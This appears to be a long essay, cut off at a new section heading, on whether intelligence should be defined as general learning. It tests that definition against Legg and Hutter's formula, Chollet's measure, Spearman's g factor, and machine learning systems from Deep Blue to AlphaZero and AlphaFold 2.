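# Should Intelligence Still Be Defined as General Learning? What Recent Machine Learning Results Show

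## What does it mean to define intelligence as general learning?

To define intelligence as general learning is to treat it as a single ability that a person, animal or machine can use to learn almost any subject, including entirely new ones. This is one of the oldest views of intelligence. Its main rival treats intelligence as a collection of separate skills, each suited to its own kind of task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the learning view from Aristotle through John Locke, who pictured the mind as a blank slate, to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine might learn the way a child does. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have held both views. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, defined AI in 1968 by the tasks a machine could perform, whereas John McCarthy, another pioneer, emphasized tasks that the machine had never seen and that nobody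 had prepared it for.

In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, but it could do nothing except play chess. An ordinary ten-year-old plays chess badly, but she can learn to play it better, and with the same brain she can also learn to cook and to speak French. Deep Blue was more intelligent than the child if intelligence means skill at a difficult task, but the child is far more intelligent if it means the ability to learn, which Deep Blue arguably lacked.

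Chollet gives a reason for siding with the child. Because nobody is born knowing chess, a strong player such as Kasparov must have learned it using abilities that would help him in many other subjects. His chess is therefore good evidence of his other abilities. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers used their own general ability to give it its skill. Its chess is almost no evidence of what else it could do. Deep Blue is the standard example of a narrow system, an AI system that performs well in one domain and is useless outside it.

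### Three statements of the concept

"The ability to learn" is still vague, and people who have tried to make it exact have ended up with noticeably different things. The most ambitious attempt is mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that sentence into a formula:

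$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and past actions and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or a market. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The goal sits inside the environment, in the pattern of rewards.
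- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
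- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. The No Free Lunch theorem, a result about optimisation, is a deeper obstacle, because it shows that any two methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Anyone who calls a learner general therefore has to favour some problems over others. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, on the ground of Occam's razor (among hypotheses that fit the data, prefer the simplest). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the half of the definition that concerns performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves admit that the length of the shortest program depends somewhat on the language in which it is written,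 and that a change of language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

Deep Blue scores very low under the formula. Its $V$ for chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that keeps a table of which action led to which reward, repeats whatever has worked best 90% of the time, and acts at random the other 10%. The simple learner ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit trivial regularities in a vast number of simple environments, which Deep Blue cannot. Legg and Hutter find this reasonable, and it is at least consistent with a measure that rewards breadth. But the simple learner would be useless for almost anything a person might want from a machine. Legg and Hutter also leave open whether a human would score much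 higher than some learning algorithms, since the human brain is so specialised for processing data from human senses.

Another objection is that the formula measures competence rather than intelligence. Learning affects the score indirectly, because an agent starts without knowing which environment it faces and collects more reward if it works this out quickly. But the formula counts only reward, so a robot that loses an arm will score lower in many environments even though its capacity to learn hasn't changed. An agent with a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would also score as high as one that worked the answers out. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this sort to argue against the Turing test. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, as long as it does so in a huge range of environments.

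This reply holds up fairly well for the full sum. $E$ includes every computable environment, so there is no environment left in which the look-up table could fail, and the difference between learning and stored answers has no practical effect. The reply is weaker for actual tests. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, grant that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". Any real test uses a finite sample of environments, so an agent with stored answers for that sample can match a real learner on the test and then fail in an environment outside it.

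Chollet's definition starts from exactly this gap. A developer, he argues, can "buy" skill on any task that is known in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He gives the example of a program that stores past situations and, faced with a new one, looks up the nearest match. Given enough data, a program of this kind could master any video game while having almost no power to deal with anything new. So he defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill it gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Each task contributes, schematically,

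$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full measure averages these contributions over a range of tasks, with a weight for how much we value each task. "Priors" is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. "Experience" is the relevant and new information that it takes in during training, again relative to the length of the solution. "Generalization" stands for the difficulty of getting from the training situations to the test: how much one would have to add to the simplest program that handles the training cases, given what the system started with, before it could handle the test cases too.

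Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with equal generalization difficulty. Both start with priors that cover a tenth of the solution, but one needs experience worth three tenths of the solution and the other needs seven tenths. Adding priors to experience gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the faster learner scores twice as high. Deep Blue scores close to zero because its engineers built in the solution and left nothing to generalize.

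Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He thinks it is a mistake to measure all possible minds on a single absolute scale, and that we can sensibly assess generality only across tasks within human experience. He considers human generality real but limited. For example, people navigate very well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

The weak point of his definition, to my reader's eye as to his own footnotes, is the line between priors and intelligence.

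Chollet holds that people learn so quickly because of innate assumptions. Infants already expect the world to contain solid objects and agents with goals, and they have a rough sense of number and space. Yet these priors are in the denominator of his measure of intelligence, so they lower the score. To resolve this, he separates knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, from built-in learning strategies, which he treats as intelligence itself. He concedes that the separation is partly subjective, because knowledge also makes further learning easier. This hardly matters for Deep Blue, but it matters a great deal for a system trained on a large part of the internet before anyone tests it. That training can be counted as experience, as prior knowledge, or as what made the system a good learner, and the score depends on which is chosen.

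*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to skill-acquisition efficiency, while granting that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet would probably not object much. He presents his definition as a useful target for research and doesn't claim to have found the one true meaning of the word. His exact measure also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. In practice he uses a benchmark called ARC, a fixed set of visual puzzles for scoring and comparing systems.

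Yudkowsky and Soares give the loosest version of this definition, without formulas, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They advise anyone who wants to assess generality: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." Deep Blue had extensive knowledge of chess but could not have learned checkers, let alone how to drive to a shop for milk. In their example of two newcomers to a town, Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can get to an address she has never visited, find a way around rush-hour traffic, and perhaps lay out the streets of another town.

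Yudkowsky and Soares say that they have no formal theory of generality and cannot quantify the range of challenges a mind can meet. They treat generality as a matter of degree, and say that humans are much more general than mice but that neither is close to universal. Chollet distinguishes several degrees. A program that can sort new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing thousands of others generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never entered would generalize broadly. Extreme generalization is his term for handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he credited only humans and possibly some other animals with this ability.

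The advice is easy to apply in clear cases, but "how much it learns" does not settle whether a system that learns many subjects slowly is more general than one that learns a few very fast. Still, an observer following either this advice or Chollet's definition would look at how a system changes when it meets something new, and discount what it could already do. Legg and Hutter's definition lacks this feature.

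### What "general" describes

Arguments about general intelligence are confusing partly because people use "general" to describe learning procedures, finished systems and differences between humans.

A learning procedure is the architecture and training method that produce a trained system. It is general if it yields skill in many domains when run afresh on each. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a variant of the procedure behind the Go program AlphaGo later broke records in chess. But a trained Go player produced by this general procedure may still be as narrow as Deep Blue. Chollet makes this distinction in his formalism, where he calls the training algorithm the "intelligent system" and the network it outputs for one game a "skill program".

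A trained system is general in another sense if it is already competent in many domains. The obvious candidates are broadly trained models, which are single models trained on very varied data and used for many kinds of task. A large language model that can explain a contract and repair a computer program has wide competence, but it may not be good at learning, because its developers may have covered both domains in the training data. Chollet makes the same complaint about tests that combine many tasks. If developers know all the tasks beforehand, a test with more tasks still measures skills rather than the ability to learn.

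In people, the two senses of intelligence almost always describe the same thing. The brain that learns French also speaks it, and keeps learning as it does. Ordinary language never needed separate words for the learner and the product of learning, which may be why the word "intelligence" causes so much trouble when applied to machines.

The third use of "general" comes from the psychology of human ability and rests on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, a person's standing on one test exactly determines their standing on the other. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, at least with a straight line. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to accompany low scores on the other. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations among six measures of schoolchildren's performance: classics,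 French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. All fifteen pairs correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Psychologists have since repeatedly found the same pattern, called the positive manifold, with very different tests.

The g factor is a statistical summary of that pattern. Spearman calculated a single score for each child that correlated with all six measures, from 0.65 for music to 0.96 for classics. In modern test batteries, the g factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Because it describes differences within a population, a person's g can be high or low only in comparison with other people's.

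Godfrey Thomson showed that a g factor can appear in test scores even if people have no single ability to learn. His contemporary Spearman had more or less taken the factor as direct proof of such an ability. Suppose the mind consists of a very large number of small, independent processes, and each test draws on some of them. Any two tests will then share a few processes, so their scores will correlate positively and produce a g factor. Chollet makes a similar comparison with physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing would all correlate, so one could extract a fitness factor from them. Nobody would conclude from this that a very fit person can cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus.

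A second difference between g and the general-learning concept is that g concerns why some people do better than others, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to know why people can learn things that mice cannot. Similarly, a study of why some runners finish a marathon ahead of others would not explain why humans can run and snakes cannot. The existence of g is some evidence for a shared ability, but much of the case for general learning rests on comparisons between species, and now between machines, which Spearman's data do not cover.

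### How a concept can succeed or fail

Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, suggests a way to evaluate concepts such as intelligence, whose definitions are not true or false in the way that measurements are. He describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". For example, the claim that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many more specific claims, such as that Tyson would lift heavier weights, win a wrestling match and grip harder. It does not depend on a mysterious essence of strength. The shorthand works because the specific claims tend to be true or false together.

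On this account, evidence can justify abandoning a concept. If arm strength did not correlate with grip strength, and neither correlated with winning fights, there would be a fair case for giving up the word "strength". People can also apply a good concept too broadly. Tyson might outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger but lift less, in which case it is a mistake to insist that one of them must be stronger overall. Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

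His main piece of evidence is a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. With a correlation of 0.72, students who score one standard deviation above average in the verbal part score, on average, 0.72 standard deviations above average in mathematics. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.52, so the two scores share about 52% of their variance, and the other 48% or so of the variance in one has no linear relation to the other. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, roughly 15 in every 100 students who are exactly one standard deviation above average in the verbal part will be below average in mathematics.

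Alexander compares this SAT correlation with the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands, and concludes that intelligence is useful in much the way that strength is. The comparison may be even more striking than he suggests, because the grip figure comes from one test done with each hand, while the SAT figure comes from two different tests. But verbal and mathematical questions are both pencil-and-paper work that schools teach, and students who take the SAT have a lot of schooling in common, so a high correlation between the two scores does not show that either predicts how fast someone learns to cook.

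Kasparov could be tested on something other than chess, which would have made no sense for Deep Blue. According to Alexander, Kasparov took an IQ test and scored 135, around the 99th percentile. Alexander finds it remarkable both that the best chess player on earth scored lower than some professors at a local university would, and that someone who stood out purely for chess scored so high on a test of other things.

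We also have reason to expect a correlation to persist in new cases only if it has a cause. The causes for strength include age, health and hormones, which affect all of a body's muscles at once. Alexander lists schooling, nutrition, health, genes and features of the brain as causes for human intellect. He extends the argument to other species and machines. Humans beat chimpanzees at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, beat its predecessors at both. The proposed shared cause for the models is a larger network with more training data. This step is the most speculative, because successive models from one company differ in many ways at once, and scores across a handful of releases would rise on almost anything the developers were trying to improve.

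*The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu, takes the opposite view, that the word "intelligence" explains nothing. It compares the word to phlogiston, the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain fire, and argues that attributing a future AI's advantage to its intelligence yields no new prediction about what the AI would do. The essay proposes two exercises. One is to delete the word from a sentence and see whether anything is lost, as when "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology". The other is to replace the word with "magic" and see whether the reader knows any less.

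A reply in the essay's comments compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, even without an account of its muscles, because it rules out other explanations, such as a head start or rivals who were not trying. Similarly, crediting a general's victories to his intelligence rules out that he won merely because he had more troops or better weapons. The reply seems right that the word "intelligent" excludes some explanations.

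Another commenter pointed out that winning four battles in a row still doesn't establish general intelligence. Out of sixteen equally able generals, one on average will win four even battles in a row by luck. Even if the winner wasn't just lucky, he may be skilled only at battles. To find out whether his ability extends further, one would have to see how he does at something other than war.

"Intelligent" means more than "good at chess" or "good at war" only if it helps to predict performance somewhere other than where the evidence came from. Calling Kasparov intelligent because he played chess well did predict his performance elsewhere, to a degree, but the same inference would have failed completely for Deep Blue. *The Futility of Intelligence* is right that the word is empty when its use predicts nothing that could turn out false, but wrong about uses that make such predictions and get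 them right.

### Four predictions

Put in those terms, the general-learning concept commits its holders to at least four claims about machines that evidence could overturn.

1. Abilities rise together. A system that is better than others at one kind of task should tend to be better at other kinds as well, as with Spearman's schoolchildren. Correlations near zero across a varied set of systems and tasks would count heavily against the concept.

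2. Learning transfers to new domains. Transfer is the use of what a system learned in one domain to do better in another. Beth, with her map, should need less time in the next town than someone who starts from nothing. If every new domain demands its own full supply of data, whatever the system has learned before, the prediction fails.

3. General learning procedures beat hand-built specialists. Alexander takes this from what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the Bitter Lesson: clever attempts to program human understanding into a machine keep losing to methods that simply learn from more data with more computing power. Lasting leads for specialists with built-in knowledge, in fields where both sides had similar resources, would be evidence against it.

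4. One overall score ranks systems usefully. Legg and Hutter count it as a merit of their measure that it places all agents on a single scale. A useful score has to do more than sum up past results. It should help to forecast how a system will do on a task that played no part in the score. Alexander's own account implies a limit here, since a single ranking should work for Tyson and the grandmother and may mean little for Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

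Some of these predictions could be true while others are false. If a developer trained one model on separate material for every domain, and added more of all of it each year, the model's abilities would rise together even with no transfer between them. A learning procedure could also beat every hand-built rival in one field after another but produce only narrow systems, each as helpless outside its field as Deep Blue was outside chess. Success on the first or third prediction is therefore weaker support for a single ability to learn than it seems. The second prediction, on transfer, comes closest to what Chollet, Yudkowsky and Soares mean by intelligence.

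Four outcomes are possible. If the predictions hold for machines about as well as they do for people, we have reason to keep the concept as it is. If they hold only within limits, for instance for learning procedures but not for the systems those procedures produce, we should narrow the concept and state the limits. If performance depends on several abilities that vary separately, or on knowledge that a learner takes from others, we should split the concept into parts and expect the parts together to predict performance better than the whole. If the word "intelligence" adds nothing once we know how a system does on particular tasks, XiXiDu was right, and we should drop the concept.

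## Do superhuman narrow systems count against the concept?

In 1958 three AI pioneers, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue was such a machine, but it was a narrow system. Later programs surpassed people at Go and learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and they were just as narrow. These successes suggest an argument against the general-learning concept:

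1. Experts believed that certain hard tasks, such as chess, Go and working out the structure of proteins, required general intelligence.
2. Machines without general intelligence now do those tasks extremely well, in some cases better than any human.
3. If a machine without general intelligence can do a task, the task does not require general intelligence.
4. Those tasks therefore never required it, and general intelligence predicts less about performance on hard tasks than experts believed.

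Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a version of this argument in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. The essay was online by 19 August 2014, more than a year before a program first beat a professional Go player. Armstrong wrote that researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence since the field began, but had made their great progress in narrow areas such as chess, the television quiz Jeopardy! and self-driving cars. He argued that anyone who estimated in 1956 how feasible general intelligence was should have lowered that estimate since.

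Armstrong was more interested in whether a general intelligence would be any good than in whether people could build one. People commonly assume that one of the best ways to do well in a domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. Armstrong wondered what would follow if a generalist were always far worse than a specialist. He didn't accept humans as a clear counterexample, because people would probably be hopeless at predicting what a random complicated computer program would do.

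Armstrong also gave three counters to his own argument, though he had doubts about each. Engineers might connect many specialists into one good generalist, but very different systems may not work well together. They might build a system that is very good at writing programs for specific tasks, but the ability to program anything may itself require general intelligence. Or they might approximate AIXI, the theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but attempts to do this had not got far. Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence is possible, but thought it might be a lot harder than people imagine. He later added a small numerical model in which it is better to build a specialist.

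The commenter Wei Dai objected that if specialists were the better design, evolution should have produced a separate species for each niche that humans now specialise in, such as chemical engineering. Instead, a single species moved into all of them. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human society took a long time to become as powerful as it is now. He thereby concedes that one rather limited general ability was enough to take over a huge number of specialised jobs.

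### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

How much the narrow successes count against general learning depends on where each system's skill came from. Nearly all of Deep Blue's skill came from people. It looked ahead through possible sequences of moves and scored the positions they led to. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe 480 purpose-built chips that together examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. Each chip scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns, most of which the engineers had designed and weighted by hand.

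One group of patterns concerned rooks. A rook is normally worth less when one of its own pawns blocks its path, but the engineers gave the rook about half the value of an open path if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. According to Campbell and colleagues, this refinement was critical in the second game against Kasparov. The 1996 version of Deep Blue had only about 6,400 patterns and lost to Kasparov 4–2. The team then spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring system, and added some of the new patterns to address particular problems in the 1996 games.

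Grandmasters also wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards popular moves when the book ran out. Very little of this was machine learning. One automated tool showed that the engineers had set the values for pawns sheltering a king too low, and another flagged doubtful patterns for people to examine. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

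This approach failed for Go because nobody could write down what makes a position good. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes Go as so subtle that programs had to learn this knowledge from data. DeepMind's AlphaGo did so with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that judges positions. The networks learned first from millions of moves by human experts, then from games that AlphaGo played against itself. People still supplied the rules, the search method, some hand-designed inputs and the fact that a position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. The paper reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the human European champion 5–0, which experts had thought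 was at least a decade away.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A year later DeepMind removed human games from the training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes the resulting system, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. It won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Its designers still used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight training examples, and they tuned its search to Go.

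AlphaZero did not use these either. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward, so a method for several games could not rely on it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one procedure to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

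1. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, is the expected result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. Before each move the program simulates 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet examined much. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
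3. The program picks moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends with a result $z$: −1, 0 or +1.
4. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and plays more games with the improved network.

The first term in the formula penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network expected 0.2 and the player won, this term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term gets smaller as the network's first guesses come closer to the moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the weights from growing too large, and the constant $c$ sets its strength. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess. For each game, Silver and colleagues supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board and the moves as a grid, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game.

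They then played a 100-game match against a leading program in each game: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and, in Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| Game | Self-play games in training | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
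| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

Like Deep Blue, Stockfish and Elmo combined fast search with hand-designed knowledge. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only about 80,000, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. But the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, and AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. We therefore can't tell from the match results exactly how much of the advantage came from learning.

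Between 1997 and 2017, the hand-built part of a champion program shrank from thousands of patterns and an opening book to little more than the rules. AlphaZero found the twelve most common human chess openings by itself. This fits the Bitter Lesson, but the trained programs were no broader than Deep Blue. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not accept a Go position because its input was an 8-by-8 grid with 119 layers, while Go needs a 19-by-19 grid with 17.

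### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, is different because its designers put a lot of specialist knowledge back in. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and scientists had tried for more than fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. According to *Starting at Go*, by around 2010 researchers had begun to move from pure physics to clues from evolution. Across related species, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, even when they are far apart on the chain.

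In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) gave their network these clues as aligned sequences from related proteins. They also built geometry into its design. For any three amino acids, the distance from the first to the third can't be greater than the other two distances added together, so the network updates its estimate for each pair using the other two pairs in the triangle. The network still had to learn which patterns go with which shapes, and it learned to place hydrogen bonds without an explicit rule for scoring them.

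The team trained the network mainly on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, which were available for about 100,000 distinct proteins. They then added the network's predictions for about 350,000 other sequences and trained a new network on the combined data. In 2020 they entered the system in CASP14, a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the team that assessed the entries, called the result astonishing.

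AlphaFold 2 had limits even within protein structure prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins.

AlphaFold's designers could not have copied AlphaZero's method of generating its own training data. AlphaZero produced 44 million chess games in nine hours, but determining a single protein structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in physics and geometry with helping the network learn much more efficiently from limited data. The trend towards less hand-built knowledge therefore held when training data were easy to produce, but reversed when they were not.

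### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI system might improve so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world. Among other things, they disagreed about whether powerful AI would come from a few simple, general ideas or from a huge accumulation of specialised knowledge and components. AlphaGo Zero became a new case in that dispute.

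In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded the Go tactics that people had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age, and the program got better. If accumulated human knowledge were the main obstacle to rapid progress, he argued, this should not have happened. He also pointed out that Go programs had taken only about two years to go from never beating a professional to being so far ahead that their developers were losing interest in the contest. He admitted that this was faster than he would have predicted, and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

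Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that work across a wide range of problems. Computers can sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions from a few lines of mathematics. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he saw no reason to think that it was the last one needed, or even close to it. Most real software combines simple tools in complex ways, and the hard part is managing the complexity. In his view, the best evidence about broad ability would come from systems that are broad, such as the human brain, which is arguably very complex.

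Both were partly right. Yudkowsky's evidence counts against the idea that a machine must inherit a field's accumulated knowledge to master it, at least for Go. But it concerns skill in one field, and Hanson's main claim was about tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. The fact that a Go program improved as its designers simplified it doesn't show whether a simple program could also run a warehouse. AlphaZero, announced less than two months later, strengthened Yudkowsky's case by showing that the method also worked for chess and shogi. It did little to answer Hanson, because the three games cover very little of the range of tasks in an economy.

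### Does the argument work?

The claim that experts believed these tasks required general intelligence is stronger for some tasks than for others. It is fair for chess, given what Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote. The prediction that success at Go was a decade away was about difficulty, and a task can be very hard without requiring general intelligence. Protein researchers were already using physical simulation and specialised statistics, so few of them can have thought their problem required general intelligence.

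Even if we accept the claim for all three, the argument refutes less than it seems to. The old belief about chess was that only a system with general intelligence could play it well. Deep Blue showed that this is false by playing well without general intelligence. The general-learning concept makes a claim in the other direction, that a system with general intelligence can acquire many different skills. A counterexample to that claim would have to be a good general learner that failed to learn new subjects, so a system without general intelligence can't be one, however well it plays chess.

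The online reference entry *general intelligence* uses bees and beavers to distinguish narrow ability from general ability. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers are born able to build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Nobody takes the beaver's skill at building dams as evidence that humans lack a general ability to learn. Deep Blue is like the beaver, except that its skill at chess came from engineers instead of evolution.

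The narrow systems did weaken one use of the concept, inferring general intelligence from skill at a hard task. Suppose that one system in ten is general and that every general system can master chess. If no narrow system could master chess, any system that did would certainly be general. If half of the narrow systems could, the probability that a system that mastered chess is general would be only $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45)$, or about 18%. Each time a narrow system masters a skill, that skill becomes weaker evidence that a machine is general.

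Superhuman narrow systems also weaken the idea that one overall score can rank all systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for AI systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. Schneider uses such systems to criticise the assumption that AI progresses in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. AlphaZero supports her criticism, because it went from random play to superhuman chess in a few hours without ever resembling a human-level general intelligence.

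### Is the generality in the learning procedure?

Defenders of the general-learning concept can reply that critics should look for generality in the learning procedure rather than in the trained systems. A commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly suggested in 2014 that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module" that isn't generally intelligent itself but can generate specialised modules for particular domains. That is a fair description of the AlphaZero procedure, which produced separate chess, shogi and Go players with almost the same settings.

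*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. It did better than one might have expected, because the type of neural network DeepMind used suits chess and shogi less well than Go. In Go, a pattern of stones works the same way anywhere on the board, while the rules of chess and shogi depend on position, and a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, the same algorithm could also excel at Atari video games. These results support the prediction that general learning procedures beat hand-built specialists. They are also evidence against Armstrong's suspicion that generality always sacrifices too much performance, at least for procedures.

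AlphaZero does not support the prediction that learning transfers to new domains. DeepMind started from random weights for each game, so the shogi version gained nothing from the 44 million games of chess. A human chess master who took up shogi would already know how to plan an attack and look ahead. AlphaZero's training procedure also does badly by Chollet's standard of skill-acquisition efficiency. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman level after about five million games. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million. The procedure was general in that it worked on several games, but it learned very inefficiently by human standards.

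A sceptic can also question how far even this kind of generality extends. Board games have exact rules, are easy to simulate and have a clear score, and AlphaZero depended on all three. It used the rules to work out what would follow from each move, simulation to generate millions of games, and the final result $z$ to correct the network. Someone learning to run a company has no exact rules for predicting the effect of a price rise, cannot replay the same year a million times, and may find that people disagree about whether the company did well. Atari games are still easy to simulate and keep score, and olympiad mathematics also has a clear score when a program can check the proofs.

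Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go was easy, but it doesn't show that the procedure would work in domains where a learner can't practise easily.

AlphaFold 2 is the best of the five systems for testing the sceptic's view, because it worked on a real scientific problem with no perfect simulator. It still had a clear score, the distance between predicted and measured atoms, and decades of laboratory results to learn from. Its success shows that machine learning can go well beyond games. But its design was different from AlphaZero's and had far more built-in knowledge about its subject. The two programs share only general ingredients, such as neural networks trained by gradually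 adjusting their weights, and Hanson could reasonably count those as more tools in the collection.

None of the five systems tests Armstrong's worry about generalists themselves, because each finished system was a specialist. To test it, someone would have to train a single model on many domains at once and compare it with the specialists in each.

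## Why did broadly trained models overtake many specialised ones?

AlphaZero's designers trained a new network for every game. Developers of large language models instead train one network on an enormous mixture of text, code and often images, and people use it for contracts, chemistry homework and software. In 2014, Armstrong wondered what would follow if a generalist were always far worse than a specialist. By late 2026, broadly trained models had matched or passed specialised systems in competition mathematics, medical exam questions and much of financial text analysis, but not in weather forecasting, protein structure prediction or chess.

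### Sutton's lesson

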